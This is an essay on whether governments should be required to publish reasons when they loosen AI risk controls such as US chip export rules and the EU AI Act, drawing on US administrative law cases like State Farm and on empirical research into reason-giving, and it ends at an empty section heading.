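# Should governments be required to publish reasons when they loosen AI risk controls?

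## What a duty to publish reasons is, and how AI controls get loosened

On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that it would not enforce a rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips and AI models. Fourteen months later the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, passed a law postponing the European Union's rules on high-risk uses of AI. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), opens with 47 numbered paragraphs of reasons.

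Both were loosenings, meaning acts that weaken a risk control, whether the control is in force or only scheduled. The European legislators had to publish their reasons because EU law imposes a reason-giving duty, which is a legal requirement that officials state why they took a decision. The American officials had no comparable duty to the public.

### What governments control, and why

Developers train and run large AI models on clusters of specialised chips, and "compute" usually means these chips and the processing power they supply. Chips are physical goods, so a government can control their export much as it controls exports of other sensitive equipment. Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to control. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit body, defines them in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)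 as numerical parameters that make the results of some operations count more heavily than others. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, even without its developer's consent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and applies American export controls, explained its worry about both in the rule it later dropped, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It relied on an assessment by the Director of National Intelligence's office that AI models could enable advanced military applications, support offensive cyber operations, assist mass surveillance and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. One of its examples was a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives an amateur protocols and troubleshooting advice. BIS also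 thought the same models could do a great deal of good in the hands of vetted users, in healthcare and education for instance, which is why the rule created exceptions as well as restrictions. (So a loosening is not a mistake by definition. The old control may have been too tight.)

The EU's AI Act, which the 2026 regulation amended, also differs in that it regulates what people use AI for. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, its high-risk category includes systems for employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council list the dangers as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. These dangers affect the people the AI is used on, such as applicants wrongly rejected by a biased hiring system, regardless of which country its chips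 came from.

The duty to give reasons varies with what a control regulates. Export controls fall under national-security law, where duties to explain are weak, while the AI Act's high-risk rules fall largely under product-safety law, where such duties are normal.

### The forms that loosening takes

A government can weaken a control in at least five ways, and they leave very different paper trails.

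| Form | An AI example | What the public normally gets |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | BIS's plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, not yet carried out in May 2026 | A published repeal, usually with reasons |
| Postponement | The EU's move of its first high-risk deadline from August 2026 to December 2027 | A published amendment, with reasons |
| Non-enforcement | BIS's instruction to its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Nothing, unless officials choose to announce it |
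| Exception | The EU's removal of AI in machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements | A published amendment if the exception is general; perhaps nothing if it is for one company |
| Licence | American permission to sell advanced AI chips to buyers in China | Usually nothing; the applicant gets the decision |

This pattern arises because officials who repeal or postpone a rule have to change a legal text and publish the change, while non-enforcement and licensing leave the text alone. When GAO examined the matter a year after the press release, the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and nothing in the Code showed that the department had stopped applying it. When officials can choose how to loosen a control, their choice also determines how much they have to explain, whether or not they intend that.

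A duty that applied only to loosening would require someone to decide which acts count, and the answer isn't always obvious. The EU's 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk rules and softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, but it also banned systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The machinery change is even harder to classify. The European Parliament and Council took AI-enabled machines out of most of the AI Act to remove overlapping rules, and told the European Commission, the EU's executive, to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. If the Commission does that well, protection will be roughly what it would have been without the change. The title of the American press release continues "Strengthens Chip-Related Export Controls", because BIS issued new guidance on Chinese chips and on the diversion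 of American chips the same day.

### The parts of a reason-giving duty

A duty to publish reasons depends on who must explain, to whom, when, and what happens if the explanation is missing or bad. American law already combines these elements in several ways, and the resulting duties differ so much that "a duty to give reasons" means little until all four are specified.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the President to notify two congressional committees in advance of any proposed amendment to the export regulations, "with an explanation of the intent and rationale" (§ 4821 of the U.S. Code). The President owes this explanation only to the committees, and the section sets no penalty for failing to give it. The duty applies to amendments to the regulations, so on a plain reading it doesn't cover a licence or an instruction not to enforce.

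According to GAO, the Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, with "a concise general statement relating to the rule", before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to cancel the rule through a fast procedure. Outsiders mostly cannot sue over an agency's failure to report, because the Act bars judicial review. Most courts have read the bar to cover even whether the agency should have sent the rule to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025).

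Giving reasons is easy to confuse with other things governments do around a decision, such as consultation, which means asking people what they think. The two often happen together, but they don't have to. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 as an "interim final rule", with its reasons attached, and invited comments only afterwards, until mid-May. Officials can also consult at length and then never explain their decision.

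Publishing data is also different from publishing reasons. On its page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS posted a dashboard showing how much chip processing power each country could receive and how much BIS had licensed so far. The dashboard would let a reader see that a country's total had gone up, but not why BIS had approved any particular sale.

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a government decision was lawful and, in some systems, whether officials gave adequate reasons for it. A court can review a decision without considering the reasons, for example by asking whether the agency had the power to make it. Officials may also owe an explanation that no judge is likely to assess, as with the notice to the two committees.

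### The ordinary American position

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 is the governing statute for most federal agencies. An agency that wants to make, change or repeal a rule usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose.

What gives that statement its weight is the possibility of a lawsuit. A court can set aside an agency's action if it finds the action "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case, decided by the Supreme Court in 1983 and known as *State Farm*, gives the phrase its content. An agency fails the test if it

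- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that runs against the evidence in front of it, or
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise.

According to the Congressional Research Service, judges assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted, and typically send the decision back or strike it down if those grounds are inadequate. Judges are not supposed to substitute their own policy for the agency's, but they also may not uphold its decision with a better argument than the one it gave. An agency can therefore lose because it left its best reason out of the published statement.

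Agencies have responded by writing at length. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, argue that court-made doctrine has led agencies to write "concise" statements far longer than the statute requires, to protect themselves from critical judges. This is evidence that the threat of review changes what officials write, but longer documents don't show whether it changes what they decide.

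An agency can explain a decision at length even without the prospect of court review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did so when it tightened export controls with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule filled 41 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and included a long account of risks and benefits, although the 2018 export-control statute exempts such rules from the APA's rulemaking and review provisions. BIS did not explain its decision at length when it set the rule aside.

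American law generally does not require an agency to give better reasons for loosening a rule than for tightening one. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that courts should not review a change of policy more strictly than a new policy. The agency must acknowledge the change and give a reasoned explanation, but it does not have to show that the new policy is better than the old one. Whether it is loosening or tightening, it must explain in more detail if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or if people have come to rely seriously on the old policy.

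The APA lets agencies loosen rules faster than they can normally tighten them. Under *Title 5, §553*, an agency must normally publish a substantive rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but a rule that eases a restriction can skip the wait. This exception makes sense if the wait exists to give companies time to comply, because they don't need that time when a restriction is eased, but it does nothing for the people the restriction protected.

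The duty also has exceptions. According to the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the same section does not apply where a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function". Some courts have held that a press release is not the kind of agency action they can review. Courts also presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce, though a challenger can rebut the presumption if the statute sets out how the agency should use its enforcement powers. None of these exceptions is specific to loosening, but together they cover many of the ways governments loosen AI controls: export policy, announcements and decisions to leave a rule unenforced.

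### The ordinary European position

The EU's duty is stated more briefly and also applies to legislators. *Article 296* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". Legislation is a legal act, so the duty binds the Parliament and the Council when they pass a law, as well as the Commission when it takes a decision.

Legislators fulfil this duty through recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before a law's operative articles. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, according to the guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The main recital on postponing the high-risk rules cites late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. The European Commission had already published its reasons when it proposed the change,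 in an explanatory memorandum that opens with a part on the "Reasons for and objectives of the proposal". A critic could compare the Commission's original argument with what the legislators finally adopted.

### Legislatures and presidents

Legislatures rarely have to give reasons. The APA's definition of an agency excludes Congress, which can repeal a safeguard by majority vote without an official explanation. The usual view is that legislators answer to voters instead.

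Exempting presidents is harder to justify, because much of what they do is use powers that Congress granted by statute, just as agencies do. The Supreme Court nevertheless held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the APA. *Constraining the Statutory President* points out that, as a result, the APA does not require notice, comment or an explanation when the President personally makes a decision, even if an agency would need all three to make it. A challenger can still argue that the President violated the Constitution, but cannot use the APA to object that the President gave no reasons.

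### The question

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act already requires agencies to give reasons when they loosen a control through an ordinary rule, and courts already test those reasons. The hard cases are licences, private letters, announcements that a rule will not be enforced, and decisions that a statute or the Constitution bars courts from reviewing. One question is whether a duty to publish reasons would do any good in these cases, where no judge can reject a bad reason. Another is whether the duty should apply specifically to loosening, when American law mostly treats loosening and tightening alike. Showing that the duty improves decisions to relax a control would not settle this second question, because it might improve decisions to impose one just as much.

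## What stated reasons are supposed to achieve, and the evidence that they do

Legal scholars who favour duties to give reasons mainly argue that these duties lead officials to make better decisions, commit officials to their stated reasons in later cases, let outsiders catch mistakes and abuses, and make people more willing to accept the decisions.

Some of these benefits may not depend on a judge. In *Empty Reasons?*, the Cornell law professor Edward Stiglitz (2021) lists three ways a duty to give reasons could change what officials do. Writing reasons may lead them to reflect more and to consider other people's interests. It gives a reviewer something to assess and perhaps to punish. It also puts their professional reputations at stake. Courts do much of the reviewing in American administrative law, but reflection and reputation can work without them. Stiglitz mainly had in mind judges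 and career officials, whom governments can rarely dismiss and voters cannot remove. The people who loosen AI controls are often political appointees who need to please a president, and the same pressures may not work on them.

### How giving a reason commits an official

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer set out the argument about commitment in *Giving Reasons* (1995), starting from the idea that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. As Stack summarizes the argument in *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, someone who gives a reason takes on a "prima facie commitment" to act within the scope of that reason, meaning a commitment that holds unless something weightier comes up.

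An invented case shows how this works. Suppose BIS normally refuses to license a class of AI chips for buyers in some country, and then approves one sale. If it gives no reason, the next applicant cannot tell what the approval implies. It might have turned on the chip, the buyer, the quantity or a political favour. Now suppose BIS explains that the buyer could already get equally powerful chips at home. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

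1. BIS should approve a sale if the buyer can already get equally powerful chips at home.
2. This buyer can.
3. So BIS should approve this sale.

Nothing in step 1 is specific to this buyer, so another exporter with an equally powerful chip can ask for the same treatment. To refuse, BIS has to point to a difference, such as the second buyer working for the army. Step 1 doesn't support selling a chip twice as powerful, so if BIS approves that sale too, outsiders can infer that its first explanation was incomplete. Step 2 is a factual claim that engineers can check by testing the domestic chips.

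How much a stated reason achieves depends on its wording. If BIS had written that the sale was "in the national interest", it would have committed itself to nothing, because it could have used the same words to refuse. A reason based only on one company's peculiar circumstances is nearly as useless, because it won't apply to later cases.

Commitment to a stated reason can also favour looser controls. Suppose the country's own manufacturers double the power of their chips within a year. BIS's stated principle would then support approving American chips twice as powerful as before, whatever the military consequences. BIS could still depart from the principle, but it would have to explain why. An official who foresees this has a respectable motive for saying little, because she does not yet know which later cases her reason will cover.

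The claim that giving reasons commits people to them rests mostly on logic so far. Stack points out that Stiglitz's experiments on reason-giving did not test whether people with discretion stick to their stated reasons, and he urges researchers to study this.

### From asking for a reason to judging it

Publishing a reason lets people criticise it, but someone has to do so. *The Giving Reasons Requirement* (1992), by the political scientist Martin Shapiro, describes how courts gradually take on more of this work. At first, a court checks only that the official gave a reason. Officials can meet that test with stock wording, so judges start to ask for enough detail to follow the official's thinking. To decide whether the detail is adequate, they look at the evidence and at the objections people raised, and they expect answers to the serious ones. When a court assesses those answers, it comes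 close to assessing the decision itself.

American history fits this pattern fairly well. The APA requires only a "concise general statement". Chen and Libgober (2023) recount in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* that courts were not strict about justification in the 1940s and 1950s, when agencies mostly decided individual cases. Judges became stricter after Congress gave agencies broad powers to make policy in the 1960s and 1970s, in response to that change.

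Supporters of a duty can take heart from this, since a modest requirement became a serious one. A government asked to accept a modest requirement for export controls may draw the opposite lesson and refuse. But Shapiro's process needs judges. Where a statute bars review, the duty probably stays about as weak as its drafters made it, and exposure depends on legislators, auditors, competitors and journalists. They can find an error and embarrass the people who made it, but they cannot usually cancel the decision. (Some benefits may not need outside readers at all: Deeks (2020), in *Secret Reason-Giving*, argues that reasons can be useful even when officials keep them secret.)

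### Reasons as a source of authority

Mashaw (2007), a scholar of administrative law, thinks the usual arguments for reasons in Europe and the United States omit the most fundamental one, that reasons create "authentic democratic governance". His later book, *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy*, goes further and argues that reasoned administration respects rights and equal citizenship better than lawmaking by courts or legislatures does. On this view, officials owe people reasons even if the decision would have been the same without them, because an explanation lets people assess and dispute a decision instead of merely being managed.

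Staszewski (2009) argues in *Reason-Giving and Accountability* that voters do not use elections to hold officials to account for specific policies in the way American public law assumes, and that officials should instead offer explanations that citizens with competing outlooks could accept. This argument has some force for AI controls, because a voter has one vote for a whole programme of government and hardly anyone will cast it over the performance threshold for an export licence. If Staszewski is right, however, his argument also covers legislators and presidents, whom American law mostly excuses from giving reasons.

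Stiglitz gives a more practical account of why reasons matter, summarised in an interview on UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast* (2023). He argues that voters find it hard to tell whether a technical policy serves them or a lobby, so they distrust legislators who write such policies. Legislators therefore set broad goals that voters can judge and leave the details to agencies, which have to give reasons and submit to review by someone else. In his view, agencies earn trust by accepting these constraints. The theory relies on both constraints, and an agency that publishes reasons nobody can challenge has accepted only the first.

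Stiglitz's experiments support part of this. In *Reasoning Dividends* (2022), a chapter of his book *The Reasoning State*, he separates the effect of the decision from the effect of the procedure around it, and finds that both raise observers' trust. Stack adds, from the book, that reasons improve people's opinion of a decision most when the decision looks dubious. A government with a poor case for dropping a safeguard may therefore gain more from publishing an explanation than one with a good case, so greater public acceptance is weak evidence that a loosening was sound.

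### When having to explain oneself helps

Stiglitz also tested whether having to give reasons changes the decisions themselves. In one set of experiments, people played a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with a partner who has no say. Players who had to explain themselves gave more away, and the effect seemed particularly strong when they expected somebody to review the explanation. The abstract of his paper *Bureaucratic Reasoning* puts more weight on review, reporting that a duty to give reasons powerfully deterred abuse of a position of trust, but "principally" when someone then reviewed the reasons for reasonableness. This suggests that such a duty would be less effective without review by courts, although the reviewer in such a game need not be a judge.

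Psychologists had been studying the same problem for longer, under the name of accountability. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of experiments to find out when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that people become more self-critical if they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose opinions they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and judges people on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome.

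People who must justify a decision to an audience whose views they do not know have to anticipate objections from several directions. If they know the audience's views, they can save effort by agreeing with them. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to spend the effort defending what they did. Even when the audience's views are unknown and people have not yet committed themselves, the extra thought may achieve nothing, because they may still not see a better way to approach the problem. Accountability can also push people towards the option that is easiest to justify, which may not be the best one.

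Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) found something similar among staff from several advertising agencies. In a simulated meeting about an advertisement, having to answer for their choices did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and could lead them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) reviewed this literature and warned that accountability was "no panacea" for intelligence failures. It called for controlled field trials of any new form of accountability.

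Lerner and Tetlock's conditions often won't hold for a minister or appointee who relaxes an AI control. She knows what the president and the chip companies want, and she may have announced the decision before anyone drafts the reasons. A reviewing court is closer to the ideal audience. Officials usually don't know which judges will hear a case, and in an ordinary APA case the judges examine the agency's reasoning more than its choice of policy. This is a reason to expect court review to improve decisions as well as paperwork, though none of these experiments tested that on real agencies.

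### Free-form reasons against structured questions

Chen and Libgober tested something closer to actual administrative procedure. In April 2021 they told 4,679 American Democrats and Republicans about a $15 billion highway bill, randomly attributing it to the respondent's own party or the other one. Some respondents had to explain their attitude to the bill in a few sentences before choosing whether to support it. Others first did a simple cost-benefit exercise, in which they said what they would pay to shorten a trip by 30 minutes, multiplied that by 10 billion, and subtracted the cost of the project. The rest did both or neither.

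Two smaller experiments used the same design. In one, with 1,975 people, the researchers described identical policies against a disease either as saving lives or as preventing deaths, a change of wording that reliably shifts how much risk people will accept. In the other, 1,171 people judged a crop insurance scheme that would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs. People often ignore such differences in scale, so in this experiment a larger gap in support between the two versions counts as an improvement.

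| What the researchers varied | Gap in support without the procedure | Change after writing reasons | Change after the cost-benefit exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which party backed the highway bill | 29.7 points | About zero | 10.9 points smaller |
| Gain or loss wording | 28.3 points | 4.4 points smaller, possibly chance | 9.5 points smaller |
| 500 or 2,500 jobs | 0.2 points | 10.1 points larger | 5.3 points larger, possibly chance |

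The first row matters most here, because partisan bias is an obvious danger when a new administration drops its predecessor's rule. Writing a few sentences of reasons did not reduce that bias, but doing a cost-benefit analysis did, and respondents seem to have benefited from attempting the analysis whether or not they got it right. Chen and Libgober suggest that cost-benefit analysis works better against biases that distort how people weigh evidence, because it changes how they process information.

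The respondents were ordinary citizens, and the researchers set no standard for what they wrote, so an agency with lawyers and critics might do better. Chen and Libgober also mention an earlier experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014), which asked people to be even-handed and warned them that they would have to justify their judgment. These instructions substantially reduced the influence of party cues on attitudes to an energy law. The two results suggest that simply demanding reasons does little to counter partisanship, and that it works better with specific questions and advance warning.

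### A natural experiment in government contracts

Stiglitz's *Empty Reasons?* studies the question outside the laboratory, in government contracting. American agencies may reserve some contracts for small businesses with socially and economically disadvantaged owners. Until March 2011, officials could award these contracts without competition and without publishing a justification. From then on, they had to justify any noncompetitive award they expected to exceed $20 million. A more senior official or other third party had to approve the justification, and the agency had to publish it. The legal standard for when officials should hold a competition stayed the same.

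Stiglitz could therefore use smaller contracts as a comparison group. He took new contracts signed between 2007 and 2015, measured how much more often agencies put the large ones out to competition after the reform, and subtracted the change among the small ones. The duty raised the rate of competition by roughly 25 to 37 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. When he repeated the analysis as if the reform had come a year earlier, he found almost no effect, as expected if the duty caused the increase. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 55 points around an estimate of 35.

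In the published version, Stiglitz (2025) also reports that sophisticated parties sorted themselves around the $20 million threshold. He takes this as further evidence that the duty mattered to them, which seems right, since they would have little reason to avoid an empty formality. The sorting also suggests that parties may avoid a duty if it has a sharp threshold.

The duty also had drawbacks. By the working paper's estimate, the number of large contracts fell by about 54% relative to small ones. The share of new awards going to firms with tribal owners fell by 35 percentage points, while the share going to firms with addresses around Washington rose by 21, perhaps because they had better access to lawyers. Stiglitz cannot tell whether the missing contracts were favouritism that officials were ashamed to defend or good projects that they abandoned because of the paperwork.

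This is the most relevant field evidence for a duty on loosening, because officials had to explain themselves only when they departed from the default, as they would under a rule requiring reasons only for weakening an AI control. But the reform combined publication with approval by someone else, so their effects cannot be separated. Officials may also have chosen the default simply to avoid the extra work of justifying the alternative. That would count as success if the default is usually right, as Congress believed about competition. But when a government proposes to loosen an AI control, people disagree about whether existing controls deserve the same presumption.

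### Boilerplate, rationalisation and insincerity

Sceptics have doubted the value of official reasons for about a century. The legal realists, among them the American judge Jerome Frank, held that judges usually reach a decision on other grounds and find the reasons afterwards. Stiglitz does not share their conclusion but concedes that political scientists have shown persuasively how far political affiliation dominates voting on the US Supreme Court. The justices publish long opinions, so publishing reasons does not remove ideology from their decisions, though it might reduce it. Testing this would require comparing the justices with similar judges who never had to explain themselves.

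Boilerplate, meaning stock wording that would fit almost any decision, is an easier way around the duty. It defeats commitment for the reason given in the chip example, and it spares officials the effort that is supposed to make them think. Generative AI could make the problem worse. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) treats accountability as an account of how and why an action came about, and warns that citizens may find the link between facts and action missing when officials rely on complex probabilistic methods. An official with a language model can now produce, within a minute, a fluent, specific-looking justification for a decision she has already made, so length and polish are much weaker evidence of work than they used to be.

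Officials may also give a specific, well-argued reason that is not their real one. Cohen (2010), in *Sincerity and Reason-Giving*, examines when legal decision-makers may lie. *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) defends a duty on judges to give sincere public justifications, against critics who say that candour can damage courts' legitimacy, make the law less clear and strain relations between colleagues. American judges have sometimes rejected an agency's decision because its stated reason was a pretext, but they need evidence of the real motive, which a published statement alone rarely provides.

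Even insincere reasons can be useful. Stiglitz cites the political theorist Jon Elster on "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", by which people who must justify themselves in public tend to adjust their demands to what they can decently defend. Schauer's mechanism also works on a liar to some extent. If BIS approves a sale as a favour and says that equally powerful chips were available locally, critics can still check that claim and hold BIS to it next time, but the public loses the chance to argue about the favour.

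### Delay

Lawyers use "ossification" for the fear that procedure makes rulemaking so slow and costly that agencies avoid it. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that analytical requirements and outside review had burdened rulemaking so much that its advantage over deciding case by case was no longer so clear. He also pointed to evidence that agencies were turning to less participatory methods to avoid this burden. Three decades later, Stiglitz said much the same in his podcast interview, explaining that agencies increasingly issue guidance documents, which formally only explain existing law but often amount to new policy. He thought the United States therefore had both too much procedure and too little.

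When researchers measured the delay, they found less of it than McGarity's argument suggests. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that the evidence "largely" disconfirmed the ossification thesis. Agencies issued many rules, and did so fairly quickly. Procedural constraints even seemed to speed rules up, although that effect might fade or reverse for proposals that had been pending a long time. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, lists earlier studies with similar findings. One study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. Another, of 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back, found that judicial review had not significantly hindered agencies in pursuing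 their goals.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) extended the Yackees' work to the volume and speed of rules between 1950 and 1990. The law professor Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that the question is what counts as too slow. He proposed judging this by the deadlines that Congress sets for rules, which agencies rarely meet, and by the opinion of people who know the agencies well. He said that a "veritable army" of these people saw ossification as a serious problem.

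Neither measure settles much. Agencies can miss deadlines because Congress set unrealistic ones or gave them too little money, and the experts Pierce relies on may remember the worst cases. The Yackees' results make general paralysis unlikely, but figures on how fast agencies finish rules are little help in assessing McGarity's point about avoidance, because policy made through guidance documents or press releases doesn't appear in them. Even in 2024, the Yackees' paper on American states, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, observed that scholars routinely assert ossification and rarely test it.

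For AI controls, which changes are delayed matters as much as how long the delay lasts. If officials have to give reasons only for loosening, the extra work makes existing controls harder to remove, including those that were badly designed or are no longer needed. Requiring reasons for tightening as well would slow any change to the rules, and new dangers may go unregulated for longer.

### What to look for in the cases

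These arguments and findings lead to predictions that actual decisions can test:

- Officials who gave a specific reason for one decision will treat similar cases alike or explain the difference. Those who gave a vague reason, or none, will change course without acknowledging it.
- If the duty applies before officials commit themselves, they will sometimes alter or abandon a loosening. If they write the reasons afterwards, they will mostly defend what they have already done.
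- Where officials can choose between a route that requires published reasons and one that does not, they will tend to choose the one that does not.
- A duty that covers only loosening will reduce the number of loosenings, and some of those it prevents will have been good ideas.
- Where a court can review the decision, officials will write longer reasons with more evidence, and they will sometimes lose because the evidence contradicts what they wrote.
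- Where no court is watching, officials will write shorter and vaguer reasons that are harder to check. The duty will still influence them if someone else can impose a cost, such as a legislature that controls their budget or an official who must approve the decision. If nobody can, it will change little beyond what the public gets to read.

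## Two American repeals: airbags, which courts could review, and gun files, which they could not

In 1981 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) repealed a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in every new car. In 2018 the State Department let a company publish files for 3D-printing guns online. Each agency gave a reason that covered only part of what it was deregulating. NHTSA objected to one kind of seatbelt and never explained why it was dropping airbags as well. The State Department pointed out that small-calibre guns were already sold in shops, which was true of rifles and pistols but not of the files.

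Opponents sued both agencies on much the same grounds. The Supreme Court made NHTSA reconsider its airbag repeal. The State Department also lost its first case, but it then issued a formal rule removing the gun files from its control list. An appeals court held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing that removal.

### The airbag rule

The Department of Transportation had required seatbelts in all new cars since 1967, but too few people wore them. Officials turned to "passive restraints", such as airbags and automatic seatbelts that stay attached to the door, which protect occupants without their having to buckle up. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year.

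The Supreme Court recounted the history of the passive-restraint requirement in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). Officials had imposed, amended, dropped and restored it in about 60 notices. For a while carmakers could instead fit an "ignition interlock", which stopped the car from starting until people buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned it as a means of compliance in 1974. One Secretary of Transportation suspended the requirement in 1976 because he expected the public to resist it, and his successor restored it within months.

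In February 1981, just after another change of president, a new Secretary reopened the question, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA took written comments, held hearings and repealed the requirement. Its published argument went roughly like this:

1. In 1977 the agency had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest.
2. Carmakers now planned to use automatic belts in about 99%.
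3. Most of these belts would detach easily, and an owner who detached one could leave it that way permanently.
4. The agency therefore could not reliably predict even a five-point rise in seatbelt use.
5. It would be unreasonable to spend about $1 billion on such an uncertain benefit, and the waste might turn the public against safety rules.

This explanation is good in one respect, because a reader can check each step. A critic can also see the gap: steps 3 and 4 are about belts, and nothing in the list is an argument against airbags.

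### What the Supreme Court required

The carmakers' association argued that judges should treat a repeal like a refusal to make a rule, which it thought they should review more lightly. The Supreme Court disagreed. The car-safety statute provided for review of orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a standard, without distinguishing between them. An agency that repeals a rule is also reversing its earlier judgment about how to carry out Congress's policy, so it has to explain why it changed its mind.

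The justices accepted that agencies must be able to adapt to changing circumstances, but saw no reason to presume that such changes favour deregulation, since they might equally call for a stricter rule. They applied the same test to repealing a rule as to making one, though they conceded that a repeal may be easier to justify because it doesn't impose the costs of a new standard.

NHTSA failed that test on airbags. Even if detachable belts were useless, the agency could have stopped carmakers from using them to comply and required airbags alone, which it still believed worked. Yet "not one sentence" of its statement discussed that option. In court, lawyers defending the repeal gave reasons such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. The justices refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not given them when it acted. All nine agreed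 on this part of the decision.

The justices also said that an agency doesn't have to discuss every alternative anyone can think of. This agency had to discuss airbags because the existing rule already allowed them and the agency had found them effective.

The justices split five to four on seatbelts. NHTSA had data from about 350,000 Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts, whose occupants used them 84% of the time, against 34% for manual belts. The agency discounted this because the cars had ignition interlocks and their buyers were unusual. The majority allowed this because experts should judge how far a field study generalises. But it thought NHTSA had overlooked that people have to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts at least sometimes, and with automatic belts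 they would stay belted even if they forgot about them. It also faulted NHTSA for not separately considering a non-detachable belt that spooled out to let people escape.

The agency had relied on uncertainty, as governments often will when they loosen controls on a new technology. The Supreme Court said that serious uncertainty can justify a repeal, but that officials cannot simply recite "substantial uncertainty". They must explain the evidence they have and, generally, why they are repealing the rule without first looking for more.

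Justice Rehnquist and three colleagues thought the agency's explanation of the seatbelt decision was adequate, though "by no means a model". He linked the agency's new view to the election of a president from another party, which he considered a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing costs and benefits within the limits Congress had set. This is the best argument against demanding much explanation from a new government. But the greater concern about cost that an election can bring does not explain why officials ignored an option they still believed would work, and Rehnquist agreed that NHTSA owed an explanation for that.

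### What happened to airbags

The ruling sent the matter back to NHTSA, which could have repealed the rule again with a better explanation. Instead, according to a later Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Transportation adopted a new standard requiring passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. Airbags themselves became compulsory only because Congress required them in a 1991 statute, which covered all new passenger cars from September 1997, fourteen years after the Supreme Court's decision.

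The lawsuit therefore had a considerable effect, but it took time. It prevented an outright repeal, and the court made the department reconsider. Nobody can say what officials would have done if they had only had to publish their reasons, but they had already published them, including the gap in them, and gone ahead with the repeal.

### Changed minds, late reasons and false ones

The Supreme Court has since refined the test in three main cases. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) dealt with changes of policy. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had tightened its policy by no longer excusing isolated swear words on television. The Court's rule about contradicting earlier findings also applies to loosening, so an agency that once found something dangerous and now permits it must explain how it views the old evidence.

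*DHS v. Regents* (2020) dealt with reasons that officials supply late. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended a programme that let some immigrants who had arrived as children stay without fear of deportation. Its original memorandum gave the programme's illegality as the reason. After a judge found this inadequate, a new Secretary wrote a second memorandum that added policy reasons. The Supreme Court held that an agency could either expand on its original reasons or make a new decision with new ones, but could not attach new reasons to the old decision. It then found the original reasons insufficient. As Davis Noll (2021) explains in *Tired of Winning*, the department had given no reason for ending the programme's main element, protection from deportation, and had not considered how people relied on the programme. The first failure closely resembles NHTSA's silence on airbags.

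In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting-rights law. The Supreme Court concluded that this reason was contrived, because he had decided to add the question first and then sought a request from the Justice Department to support it. The judges learned this from internal documents and testimony that emerged in the litigation. Without that evidence, his published letter explaining the decision would have seemed plausible.

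### How often loosenings survived in court

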